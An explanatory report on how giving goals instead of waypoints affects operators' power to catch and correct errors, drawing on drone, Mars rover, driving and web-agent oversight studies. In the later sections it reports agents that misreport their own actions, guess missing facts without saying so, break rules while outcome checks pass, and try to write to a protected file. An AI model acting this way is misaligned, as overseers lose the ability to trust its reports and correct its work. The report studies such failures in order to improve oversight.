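# How giving goals instead of waypoints changes an operator's power to correct errors

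## What a waypoint fixes and what a goal leaves open

In this report, the operator is the person who directs a robot, a military unit or a piece of software and may correct how it carries out a command. A waypoint command names intermediate points or steps that the machine or subordinate must pass through in order. A goal command names only the result the operator wants and leaves the steps to the machine or subordinate. The choice between them affects how much work the operator has to do, how well the job goes, and how easily the operator can notice and correct a mistake. Engineers who build remotely controlled machines have studied this choice since the 1960s, and armies have studied it for much longer. Anyone who hands a task to an AI program now faces it too.

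### One errand, four commands

Duke University's *Experimental Overview*, the plan for a study of drone pilots, describes a scenario in which an earthquake has damaged a nuclear reactor building. The participant has to send a small drone inside, read a control panel and get the drone out again. Some participants fly with joysticks and others set waypoints on a map. The same task could also be given as an agreed plan or as a goal alone.

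With joysticks, the operator chooses the whole route, one movement at a time. They compare each movement of the drone with the command they just gave, and can correct a mistake with the next command. The operator also judges whether the task has succeeded, by checking whether the panel is readable on the screen.

When an operator sets waypoints, software flies the drone. The operator still chooses the general route and judges the result, but no longer decides the exact path between waypoints. By comparing its position with the next waypoint on the map, the operator can see that the drone is heading down the wrong corridor well before it reaches the panel.

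Under an agreed plan, the machine drafts the route and the operator edits it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes this arrangement for software, where the agent proposes steps and the user changes, deletes or adds some before work starts. The operator can check the draft against what they know about the building, and later check the flight against the draft. But any step the operator reads carelessly stays in the plan as the machine wrote it. The operator also has to judge whether the flight produced a usable reading.

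Given the goal "read the reactor panel and bring the drone back," the machine chooses the route and may also decide when the job is done. The operator can compare the result with the request. A live video feed would show where the drone is, but the command doesn't specify where it should be at that moment.

Goals and plans also place different obligations on a subordinate, according to Miller in *Delegation Architectures*, a paper on controlling unmanned military vehicles. A subordinate given a goal must achieve it "via any means available" or report that it can't. A subordinate given a plan must follow it "regardless of outcome," or report that this is impossible. The drone errand shows why somemight prefer to give a goal. After the participant reads the panel, the experimenters play the sound of an explosion and change the building so that the drone can't leave the way it came in. Return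 waypoints set before takeoff would now lead into an obstruction, but the instruction to bring the drone back would still make sense.

### Where goal commands come from

Four fields supply most of the evidence about goal commands, and each gives them a different form.

Supervisory control means setting tasks for a machine that measures and adjusts its own movements, then watching it and stepping in when needed. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists the supervisor's jobs in the order given by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who did much to define the field. They are to plan, instruct, monitor, intervene, and learn for the next time. Commands in this tradition often mix steps with small goals. To take a nut off a bolt, an operator might program a robot arm to grip, turn half a circle and pull, and to repeat the turn if the pull meets resistance.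 The operator fixes the steps but leaves the arm to determine how many turns are needed.

In shared autonomy, a person and a program control one robot together, and the program usually infers the person's goal. Someone steering a robot arm toward a table with a cup and a bottle on it may never say which one they want. The program treats the first few centimeters of joystick movement as a goal command.

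In mission command, a military commander gives subordinates a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state and leaves the method to them. This statement, called the commander's intent, is the goal command. The U.S. Army's manual on the practice is *Mission Command* (2019).

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. For these agents, the goal command is now a product feature. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to its coding agent, contrasts an ordinary prompt, after which the agent does one piece of work and waits, with a Goal, under which it keeps working until a stated condition holds. One example Goal is to get checkout delay below 120 milliseconds for 95 percent of requests, with the correctness tests still passing. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar command.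 After each turn, a second model judges whether the condition holds. It can read the conversation but can't run commands or open files, so its judgment depends on what the first model has shown there. An operator who uses the feature therefore delegates both the choice of steps and much of the judgment about whether the goal has been met.

### Why operators give up the route

Communication delay sometimes forces operators to use more abstract commands. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, and by then the rover has acted on the previous instruction. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, explains that this delay makes it impossible to drive the rover with a joystick. For 28 years, human planners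 have instead sketched rover routes as waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart to avoid hazards.

Workload also leads operators to leave more to automation. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) models drone control as three nested loops, from innermost to outermost: keeping the aircraft stable, navigating it, and managing the mission. Keeping an aircraft stable takes so much attention that an operator with several aircraft has to leave it, and most of the navigation, to automation. Delegating can save a lot of work. In a prototype that Miller describes, an operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft to attack an airfield with as few as five selections on a screen.

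A goal also lets a subordinate or machine act on local knowledge that the operator, who is often elsewhere, may lack. *Mission Command*, from The Lightning Press, a publisher of guides to military doctrine, gives the army's reasons: the enemy may behave unexpectedly, a route may become impassable, and subordinate leaders often understand a battle better than their superiors. Similarly, in software, nobody can write waypoints for finding a bug whose cause is unknown, and OpenAI recommends a Goal when the finish line is clear but the path to it isn't.

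The Perseverance rover maps the ground with stereo cameras as it drives and can steer around obstacles that its planners never saw. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025) report in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that it has covered more than 90 percent of its distance autonomously. Drives with its navigation software averaged about 130 meters per Martian day, against 43 meters during two months when people planned each drive only as far as they could safely see. People took over in those months because the terrain had become too complex for the software, on the settings it then had, to find a path, so the threefold difference reflects the terrain at least as much as who planned the route. This also suggests that the argument from local knowledge holds only where the machine can make sense of what is in front of it.

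### Counting the routes

A hypothetical robot must travel from cell (0,0) of a grid to (10,10) by a shortest route, moving one cell right or up at a time. Every such route has 20 moves, 10 of them to the right, so the goal alone leaves 184,756 routes, the number of ways to choose which 10 moves go right. Adding a waypoint at (5,5) reduces this to 252 × 252 = 63,504, because each half of the trip has 252 routes. With waypoints at every cell on the diagonal, the robot chooses only between right-then-up and up-then-right on each of ten legs, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes, while a full list of steps leaves one.

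Suppose there is an open drain at (3,7), and nobody has mentioned it. The robot can reach that cell in 120 ways and continue from it to the goal in 120 ways, so 14,400 routes cross the drain, or 7.8 percent of the routes the goal allows. The waypoint at (5,5) excludes all of them, because a robot that has climbed to row 7 can't return to row 5 on a shortest route.

| Command | Routes allowed | Routes over the drain | First commanded position to check |
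|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 184,756 | 14,400 | after move 20 |
| Waypoint at (5,5) | 63,504 | 0 | after move 10 |
| Waypoint at every diagonal cell | 1,024 | 0 | after move 2 |
| Full step list | 1 | 0, unless the list itself includes the drain | after move 1 |

The 7.8 percent is a share of routes, not a probability. A real planner picks its route by some rule, and if that rule favors that side of the grid, the robot may cross the drain on every trip.

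An unstated constraint is something the operator wants respected but did not put into the command, such as staying out of the drain. The waypoint kept the robot out of the drain, whether the operator chose it for that reason or always goes through the middle and has never had reason to think about drains. An operator who replaces the waypoint with a goal, expecting only to save effort, removes that protection, perhaps without knowing it existed.

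However, waypoints are not safer in general. If the drain were at (3,3), it would lie on about 37 percent of the goal-only routes but about 48 percent of those through (5,5), because routes through that waypoint are more likely to pass near the diagonal. A waypoint protects against the hazards the operator chose it to avoid, and by luck against a few others. It also doesn't include the operator's reason for choosing it. If something blocks (5,5), the robot can't tell whether the operator picked that cell to avoid a drain or because it looked tidy on the map, so it has no way to pick a good substitute.

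Writing the constraints down is good advice, but it helps only with those the operator thinks of. Miller treats things to avoid as a separate kind of instruction, with "do NOT fly through this valley" as an example. OpenAI advises users to say what must not get worse while the agent works and which files and tools it may use, and Anthropic suggests conditions such as "no other test file is modified." The software engineer Addy Osmani goes a little further in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), calling for a contract before every run that also lists what is not part of the objective. Someone placing waypoints has to look at the middle of the map and may notice the drain while doing it, but someone writing a goal doesn't have to look there.

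On December 8 and 10, 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 meters along waypoints that a vision-language model, an AI model that works with images as well as text, had chosen from orbital pictures and slope data. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Afterwards JPL published a map showing the planned and actual routes. People could therefore still inspect the waypoints before each drive and compare them with the actual route afterwards. But the planned route might cross something a human planner would have avoided out of habit, unless the model had learned to avoid it or the engineers caught it in their checks.

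### Abstraction, permission and watching

People often describe all of this as one scale running from manual to autonomous. At least three things vary along it: how abstract the command is, how much the machine may do, and how closely someone watches. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, pulls them apart with a business trip. "Get me to LAX on Monday" is more abstract than an order to book a nonstop flight through a particular website, with a car and a hotel. Whether the assistant may commit $5,000 or only $100 without asking is another matter, and so is whether the boss approves each booking or simply receives the tickets. (Miller's own three dimensions are abstraction, resources and authority, and the last covers both permission to act and the duty to report or wait.)

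How specific a command is doesn't determine how closely an operator can supervise the work. A Mars rover follows waypoints, which are about as concrete as commands get at that distance, but nobody can watch it live. Anthropic's Claude Code can work toward a goal and still stop for approval, because setting a goal doesn't change which actions need the user's consent. Feng and colleagues add the case of an agent that can do very little, because it has only a calculator, but runs all day without supervision.

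The best-known scale of automation does not capture these differences. In the ten-level version that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the computer offers no help at level 1, acts after approval at level 5, allows a limited time for a veto at level 6, and ignores the human at level 10. These levels describe only permission and monitoring. An aircraft could operate at level 5 with an order to photograph a target or with an order to fly to one waypoint, and the operator would be approving very different things.

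A comparison between a joystick and a goal-driven agent usually changes all three at once, which makes the results harder to interpret. If the operator misses an error, the cause may be that the command contained no route to check against, that the operator was looking elsewhere, or that the machine was allowed to finish before anyone could object. Each cause calls for a different remedy. The three also tend to change together in everyday use, since people give goals largely to save their own attention. Claude Code's automatic mode removes approval requests within a turn, the goal command removes the pauses between turns, and Anthropic tells users who want to leave a task unattended to turn on both.

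## The steps of a correction and the time they take

A machine usually keeps working while its operator corrects it, so even the right correction can come too late. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, and give a new command. The command then takes time to work, because a signal has to cross a radio link, a motor has to slow down, or a program has to finish its current step.

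The correction window is the time from the start of an error to the point after which nobody can put it right. If N, U, C and E are the times for noticing, understanding, commanding and taking effect, and W is the correction window, the correction succeeds only if

N + U + C + E < W

The time a correction takes is counted from when the error occurs, so an operator who notices it after a minute and needs two more seconds to correct it has used 62 seconds. The time available to correct an error varies enormously. A robot vacuum cleaner that misses a corner leaves its owner hours to send it back, while a software agent that deletes the wrong files can leave its operator only seconds to act.

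Nuclear safety engineers divide human action in a similar way. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a method that staff of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed to analyze how reliably people act. It has five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. The inequality above counts the decision among the human steps and adds E, because the operator's action only starts the machine's response. The NRC has also paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to look for ways to estimate the probability that an operator needs more time than they have. A probability is the more realistic form of the condition because the time a person takes varies.

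An operator can sometimes stop the machine first and work out the problem afterwards. This removes most of U from the sum, provided that the operator has noticed that something is wrong and stopping is safe.

### What a goal does to each step

Noticing the error is often the step that changes the most. If the operator has set waypoints, a program can check the machine's position against them many times a second and sound an alarm when the gap gets too large. With only a goal, there is no set route to check against, so the operator has to recognize the error from its consequences or from a sense of what a reasonable route looks like. If they supervise several machines, an alarm may wait in a queue before they look at it.

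Understanding an unexpected movement can also take longer under a goal command. When a robot leaves a waypoint route, the operator knows it has departed from the command, and where it did so is a good clue to the cause. Under a goal command, an unexpected turn may be an error or a sensible detour around something the operator can't see, and the operator has to find out which before interfering.

Giving the new command may then be awkward, because repeating the goal will probably produce the same route. The operator must work out what to add, such as "don't take the left branch," or switch to a more detailed command, if the controls allow one. *Robotic Goal-Based Semi-Autonomous Algorithms Improve Remote Operator Performance* (Hunt, 2010) describes a robot that people directed by clicking on a point in its camera picture. Turning it by more than thirty degrees took several clicks, because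 the operator could click only on what the camera showed. Hunt concluded that the experiment should have included a simpler control for turning the robot by a chosen angle.

The machine may also have to plan a whole new route before it changes course, which lengthens E.

All four effects can go the other way. One new goal can be quicker to give than five new waypoints, and a machine that plans for itself can start a detour without waiting for instructions. An operator who doesn't have to steer may have more time to look around. So whether the total time rises or falls depends on the task, the controls and how the operator uses the time saved.

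### A ledge twenty meters away

In an invented example, a robot moving at 1 meter per second takes the wrong branch at a fork in a tunnel. That branch has a ledge 20 meters along it, so the correction window is 20 seconds.

In one version, the operator has set waypoints and a corridor around them, and an alarm sounds 1 second after the robot leaves the corridor. In the other, the operator has given only the destination. Both branches look like reasonable ways to get there, so the operator notices nothing wrong until the ledge appears on the screen, 6 meters ahead of the robot.

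| Step | Waypoint corridor | Goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 s | 14 s |
| Understanding | 4 s | 4 s |
| Giving a new command | 3 s | 3 s |
| Command taking effect | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 9 s | 22 s |
| Result | stops 11 m before the ledge | goes over the ledge after 20 s |

The last three steps take 8 seconds in both versions, so the operator has to notice the error within 12 seconds, while the ledge is still at least 8 meters away. An operator who gave only a goal notices it 2 seconds too late. This example favors the goal command, because it assumes that understanding and commanding take no longer than with waypoints.

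Moving the ledge farther away would help only the waypoint operator. If the ledge were 40 meters along the branch, that operator would have 31 seconds to spare instead of 11, but the goal operator would still notice it from 6 meters away and be 2 seconds late. Slowing the robot down would help the goal operator. At half the speed, the robot would take 12 seconds to cover those 6 meters, so the operator could stop it 2 meters short of the ledge.

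The waypoint operator has this margin because someone built the alarm and because the operator put the waypoints in the correct branch. If the operator had marked the wrong branch, the robot would have stayed inside its corridor all the way to the ledge, and the alarm would not have sounded. A ledge sensor that stopped the robot could have saved it in either version.

### How long people take to react

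The largest collection of measurements of how quickly people step in comes from research on automated cars. Take-over time runs from an alert, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. It includes noticing the alert, understanding the situation and starting to respond, but not the time the car needs to slow down or swerve. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72.

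Much of that range reflects how much time the drivers had. In one experiment, they had to brake for an obvious red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, they had a 60-second countdown before they had to take over, and they took almost 20 seconds. Drivers who have time to spare use it to check the mirrors and adjust their seat. A long average may therefore mean that people were in no hurry, so the 20 seconds is not a measure of the time a person needs.

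Other differences in takeover time come closer to a limit on what people can do. When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same studies, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. An audible alert saved 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual one, although fewer studies made that comparison. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a much larger effect for alerts, a 64.7 percent reduction in takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that surrounding traffic slowed drivers by about half a second, while the smaller review found shorter times in heavier traffic. The size of any single effect is therefore less certain than the overall finding that takeover times vary a lot.

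This variation matters because an operator has to meet the deadline for each correction. Response times have a long tail of slow reactions, so an operator whose average total time equaled the correction window would be late somewhat less than half the time, which is still far too often near a ledge. Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with slower averages had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so a design that slows people down probably also makes them less predictable. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted.

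Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulators, and drivers have some advantages over other operators: they are already at the controls, they know how to drive, and the problem is usually visible through the windshield. A person called back to a robot or a software agent may have to read through what it has been doing before choosing a response, so the 7 seconds for understanding and commanding in the ledge example may well be too short. But better alerts and free hands each save only about a second in the car experiments, while the missing corridor delayed the tunnel operator by 13 seconds. In a case like that, designers would gain more by revealing the error earlier than by speeding up the operator's reaction.

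### When delay favors the goal

Communication delay makes both the operator's picture and the machine's commands arrive late. A person driving with a joystick constantly makes small corrections, and each has its own window in which it must take effect. Suppose a robot moving at half a meter per second is drifting toward a pillar half a meter away, so the window is 1 second. If the picture and the command together take 1 second to cross the link, the operator has no time left to notice the drift. Software on the robot can steer around the pillar without using the link. In the tunnel, the operator with a waypoint corridor had 11 seconds to spare, so a 1-second delay would still have left 10.

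A delay of a few hundred milliseconds is enough to impair direct driving. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which people drove a mobile robot under six levels of delay. Their driving first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds.

People can still drive with much longer delays if they slow down. In *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies*, Litaker, Li and colleagues (2024) had operators drive a simulated NASA moon rover. Average speed fell from 3.24 kilometers per hour without delay to 2.56 with a 4-second delay and 1.76 with an 8-second delay. The operators braked more under delay and reported a higher workload, but they completed all the routes. Driving slowly gave them a longer correction window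 before each rock or crater, but it didn't fully make up for the delay. At those average speeds, the rover travels about 2.8 meters during a 4-second delay and 3.9 meters during an 8-second one. Delay may impair driving more than these figures suggest, because operators in the 6- and 8-second tests had a display that helped them predict the rover's path and about three hours of training for each delay, compared with 30 minutes in the earlier tests.

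Operators can also cope with delay by setting waypoints. Baker, Bridgwater and colleagues (2020) tested this in virtual reality in *Towards an immersive user interface for waypoint navigation of mobile robots*, with 37 participants, three of whom dropped out with nausea. Participants moved a simulated robot through an indoor space full of barrels and pillars, using both direct and waypoint control, each with no delay and with a 1-second delay. In direct control, they steered with a thumb on a trackpad, and the software blocked forward movement when an obstacle was too close. In waypoint control, they pointed at a spot on the floor and confirmed it, and the robot displayed its planned path and drove there. They could pick a new target on the way or stop the robot with a button.

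Direct control and waypoint control took about the same time without delay, but waypoint control was significantly faster with it. Among participants who used direct control first, adding the delay lowered the average usability score for direct control from 87 to 62 out of 100, but lowered the score for waypoint control only from 87 to 84. All 34 people who finished preferred waypoints under delay, and 28 preferred them even without it. Some said the delay gave them more time to think.

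The experiment also gave a weak hint of a drawback to waypoint control. Participants had to press a button whenever an arrow appeared at the side of the view. They rated waypoint control as less work, but responded to the arrows no faster. Baker and colleagues suggest that choosing a target took bursts of concentration, and that people may have paid less attention while the robot drove itself.

Evidence from a real robot is more mixed. *Comparison of tele-operation and supervisory control for navigation and driving* (Witus, Ellis and colleagues, 2010) introduced an experiment on "point-and-go" control of military ground vehicles, where the operator clicks a spot in the video and the vehicle drives there. Hunt, a co-author, reports detailed results in the dissertation mentioned above. Six students drove a tracked robot to five targets on a 45-foot course that was flat or had small or large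 wooden bumps. They used a joystick or one of three point-and-go methods, with four levels of communication dropout, the longest lasting three-quarters of a second. Each student made 48 runs, for a total of 288.

The simplest point-and-go method calculated the direction and distance to the clicked spot, then tracked the robot's own movement to drive there. Participants rated it the least difficult, at 4.03 out of 10, and found the joystick hardest, especially on rough ground and with long dropouts. But the joystick was faster, at 22.89 seconds per target against 30.05, even though Hunt had used pilot tests to choose dropouts difficult enough to give point-and-go a chance of winning. Hunt considered the differences in time too small to name a clear winner. The other two point-and-go methods followed the clicked spot from one video frame to the next, and Hunt doubted that they were reliable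 enough for the army.

Six people is a small sample. They couldn't see the robot, but they could hear it in the laboratory without any dropout, so they may have noticed problems sooner than a distant operator would. The number of stops doesn't show which method needed more correction, because letting go of the joystick counted as a stop, while under point-and-go the operator had to press an emergency key. Still, the easiest method had the most stops. Hunt thought this might be because it accelerated faster than the other point-and-go methods.

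The two experiments provide good evidence that a robot operated with a delay is easier to control when it does its own steering, and weaker evidence that it is faster. They provide less evidence about long-range goals. In both, the operator chose one visible, nearby spot at a time, so an error could last for only one short leg before the next command. Neither experiment compared waypoints with a distant goal, or deliberately introduced a wrong turn to measure how quickly operators caught it.

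Displays can also help operators deal with delay while keeping detailed control. Witus, Hunt and Janicki (2011), in *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications*, built displays that show where a robot will be after it carries out the commands still in transit. The operator doesn't have to work that out, which should shorten the understanding step.

A goal command reduces an operator's power to correct errors only where it adds more time to the four steps than it saves, and the loss matters when the steps together take longer than the window. With the same robot, a goal command can help at the pillar and hurt at the fork in the tunnel. The robot would do better at both if it handled its own steering while the operator kept a waypoint in the correct branch. *BLAST* (2016) describes a similar control system for military vehicles. Software on the vehicle guards against nearby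 hazards, and the operator can change the planned path at any point along it. Its developers used it to control a vehicle nearly 1,500 miles away over a cellular connection.

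## Errors that do not show when only the goal is given

The robot in the tunnel at least drove up to a ledge its operator could see. Other errors stay hidden because the result looks the same with or without them. Whether an operator can catch them depends on the kind of error and on how much of the work the command lets the operator see.

### Seven kinds of error

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people asked a web agent, a program that operates a browser, to work out how much two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they went four times a year. An agent can get this task wrong in at least seven ways.

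An agent asked how much aquarium passes would save a family can misread the goal and report what the passes cost instead. It can break an unstated constraint, such as by taking prices from a reseller when the family wanted the aquarium's own site. It can make a false assumption about the world, such as that the family lives outside Washington State and can't get resident prices. It can use a bad method and still reach an acceptable result, such as by guessing a child's ticket price and happening to be right. It can make a faulty step in a sound method, such as copying a price from the wrong row. It can cause a side effect outside the task, such as leaving four passes in the family's shopping cart. Circumstances that affect the goal can also change while the agent is still working, such as when the aquarium changes its prices or the family decides to move away.

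These kinds of error overlap in some cases. Guessing a price, for example, counts as a bad method if the guess is right and as a false assumption if it is wrong.

The table assumes that an operator who gives waypoints looks at the work at each one, that an operator who approves a plan reads it and then leaves, and that an operator who gives only a goal sees only the result.

| Error | Waypoints | Approved plan | Goal alone |
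|---|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | At the first waypoint that looks wrong | Before work starts, if the plan reflects the misreading | At the end, if the result doesn't fit the request |
| Broken unstated constraint | At a waypoint, if the breach shows there; the route may prevent it | Before work starts, if the plan includes the offending step | Only if the breach changes the result |
| False assumption | When a step doesn't fit what is there | Before work starts, if the plan states it | Only if the operator knows better |
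| Bad method, acceptable result | When the machine departs from the ordered steps | Before work starts, if the plan describes the method | Never |
| Faulty step | At the next waypoint | At the end, if the result looks odd | At the end, if the result looks odd |
| Side effect outside the task | Only if it happens where the operator is looking | Before work starts, if the plan includes it | Only when someone runs into it |
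| Goal overtaken by events | At any waypoint where the operator reconsiders | At the end, if the operator reconsiders | At the end, if the operator reconsiders |

### What a check of the result cannot reveal

An operator who checks only the final result compares what the agent delivered with what was requested. This check cannot catch a bad method that produces an acceptable result. It also misses side effects outside the task. For example, an operator who looks only at the savings figure will not notice a side effect in the shopping cart.

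A careful operator has some chance of noticing when the agent breaks an unstated constraint on the result, such as not using last year's prices. But the savings figure won't show whether the agent broke a constraint on how it works, such as not typing the children's names into a reseller's form.

A false assumption can in principle show up in the result. For example, a wrong ticket price produces a wrong saving, but the operator would have to know the right price already to notice, and then they would have had little reason to ask. When a goal is out of date, the result still matches the request, so the operator has to compare it with what they want now to see the error.

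*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test suite for agents, gives a compact way to write down what a result check misses. Each run gets a 1 or a 0 for reaching the goal (G), for following the rules on the way (P) and for leaving evidence that the work was done (E). The joint score is J = G × P × E, and the gap between the goal score and the joint score splits into two parts:

G − J = G(1 − P) + GP(1 − E)

Suppose 80 of 100 runs reach the goal, but 12 of those break a rule on the way and another 8 lack evidence. Checking only the results would give a success rate of 80 percent. The joint score, which counts only runs that reach the goal, follow the rules and have evidence, is 60 percent. In one of the suite's examples, a code repair passes every test but scores zero overall because the agent had earlier tried to write to a protected file.

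Measurements of real agents suggest that the gap is large, though its size depends heavily on what counts as a violation. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs in which three language models acted as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. Of the runs that the original benchmark had scored as successes, between 27 and 78 percent contained a violation, such as misstating a policy to the customer or acting against one. GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three models tested. The researchers read 131 of the cases themselves and found that some of the problems came from the benchmark's own task definitions.

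*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar pattern in runs with perfect outcome scores. In 11 instances the agent did arithmetic in its text when the rules required a calculator tool. One of these sums, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct. A far more common violation, present in 128 of 140 runs by a Claude model, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which often makes no difference. The calculator case deserves more attention because an agent that has skipped the tool once will probably skip it again, and the next sum may be wrong.

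### Errors that goals make less likely

Giving a goal helps most clearly when a waypoint is outdated, as the drone's return route was after the explosion. An operator who lists steps can also mistype one, or base one on a mistaken belief about what a web page contains. An agent that chooses its own steps can often work around these operator errors.

An agent that works around an obstacle can also hide it. Suppose the agent can't find a youth price on the aquarium's ticket page. An agent required to read the price there would have to stop and report that it was missing, but an agent given only a goal could carry on with an estimate. Participants in the Magentic-UI study below liked it when the agent changed its plan after hitting a problem, but three also wanted to see more clearly what had changed.

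### Three studies of people checking a web agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a web agent that displays its plan, a description of each action, screenshots and a live view of the browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. An agent's trace is the record of its plan, actions and stated reasons.

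The researchers first watched people use the existing system. Participants ran three jobs at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten lists of tuna appetizers from a recipe website, and ten of twelve aquarium comparisons.

In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two. In most of the failed recipe lists, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the screen. One participant noticed that a list had five of the six recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough."

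In the aquarium task, the agent most often went wrong by estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it. This happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they weren't Washington residents. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at that moment. The researchers marked generously, accepting the agent's default choices wherever a participant hadn't specified otherwise. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website and said this defeated the point, but trusted it anyway.

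The researchers then tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished job. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" version explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A "specification" version listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, along with the assumptions the agent had made. For each design, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one. They caught the wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart (9 of 23 judgments), 52 percent with the citations (12 of 23) and 65 percent with the specification (15 of 23). The specification also took longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with about six and a half for the others. Each design had its own set of tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

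For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace and linked each requirement to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged answers with this display and with the ordinary trace. The differences below are in Hedges' g, which uses the spread between observations as its unit. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g |
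|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Time, when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence (1–7), when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

So people who caught an error caught it faster, but people who missed one were more confident. The small gain in accuracy comes from accepting two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace, not from finding more errors. The reported percentages and averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display.

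### Why a reasonable process persuades people

In the comparison of short displays, participants who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same.

People used the process to catch errors. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the question required, and another said they double-checked whenever the agent's path differed from the one they would have taken. Seeing the process helps people catch misread goals and bad methods, but it does little to reveal faulty steps, because "read the ticket price" looks the same in a flowchart whether or not the agent read the right row.

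A sensible plan should reassure an operator only modestly. In an invented example, 30 of 60 answers are right, 10 are wrong because of a bad plan, and 20 are wrong because of a faulty step in a good plan. An operator who sees a good plan can rule out the 10 bad-plan cases, but 20 of the remaining 50 answers are still wrong. The chance of error has fallen only from 50 percent to 40, so seeing a good plan isn't enough to settle whether the answer is right.

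The new display may have added to the problem. The researchers made its checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green check mark beside it. The researchers suggest these marks may have raised confidence. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

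### What 12 people can show

Samples this small can show that a failure happens and how people explain it, but they give poor estimates of how often it happens. The 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 55 to 95 percent for the aquarium task, which failed in ten of twelve attempts, and 2 to 44 percent for the pizza order, which failed in one of nine. These ranges don't overlap, so it is fairly safe to say that the aquarium task was harder for this agent and similar people, but the results don't support conclusions about web tasks in general.

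The comparison of displays is less certain. The 95 percent interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made people moderately worse or much better. "No meaningful gain" means that the study didn't find one, and with only 12 people it couldn't have ruled one out. The interval for speed when people caught an error extends to 0.12, a slight slowdown. The interval for confidence when they missed an error runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero.

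Even that last interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated with a formula for independent observations, and some of the judgments in the two groups of 11 came from the same people. I expect a larger study to confirm that polished displays can raise confidence without improving accuracy, since the participants' own explanations fit that finding so well, but I would not rely on the figure of 0.85.

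### How agents fill in what a request leaves out

An agent that meets a gap in a request can ask about it, work around it or guess. To measure the effects of different kinds of gap, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 computer tasks and removed the goal, the background information or the constraints, or made them vague. They then did 20,160 runs with five models in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. They marked every run against the full original task, including rules the agent had not been shown.

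| What the request lacked | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background information | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An operator would probably notice a missing goal, because most of the work doesn't get done. Without the constraints, the agents finished as often as before, but none of the finished runs was acceptable. That zero is partly due to the design of the tasks, which included tools that broke the rules. No agent can reliably obey a rule it hasn't seen, so the figure isn't a failure rate for everyday work. The difference between the rows is more informative than the zero.

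Answering the agents' questions would have helped little when constraints were missing. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked a question received full information, success would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when the constraints were missing. An agent can proceed without knowing a constraint, so it has less reason to ask than an agent that is stuck without a goal.

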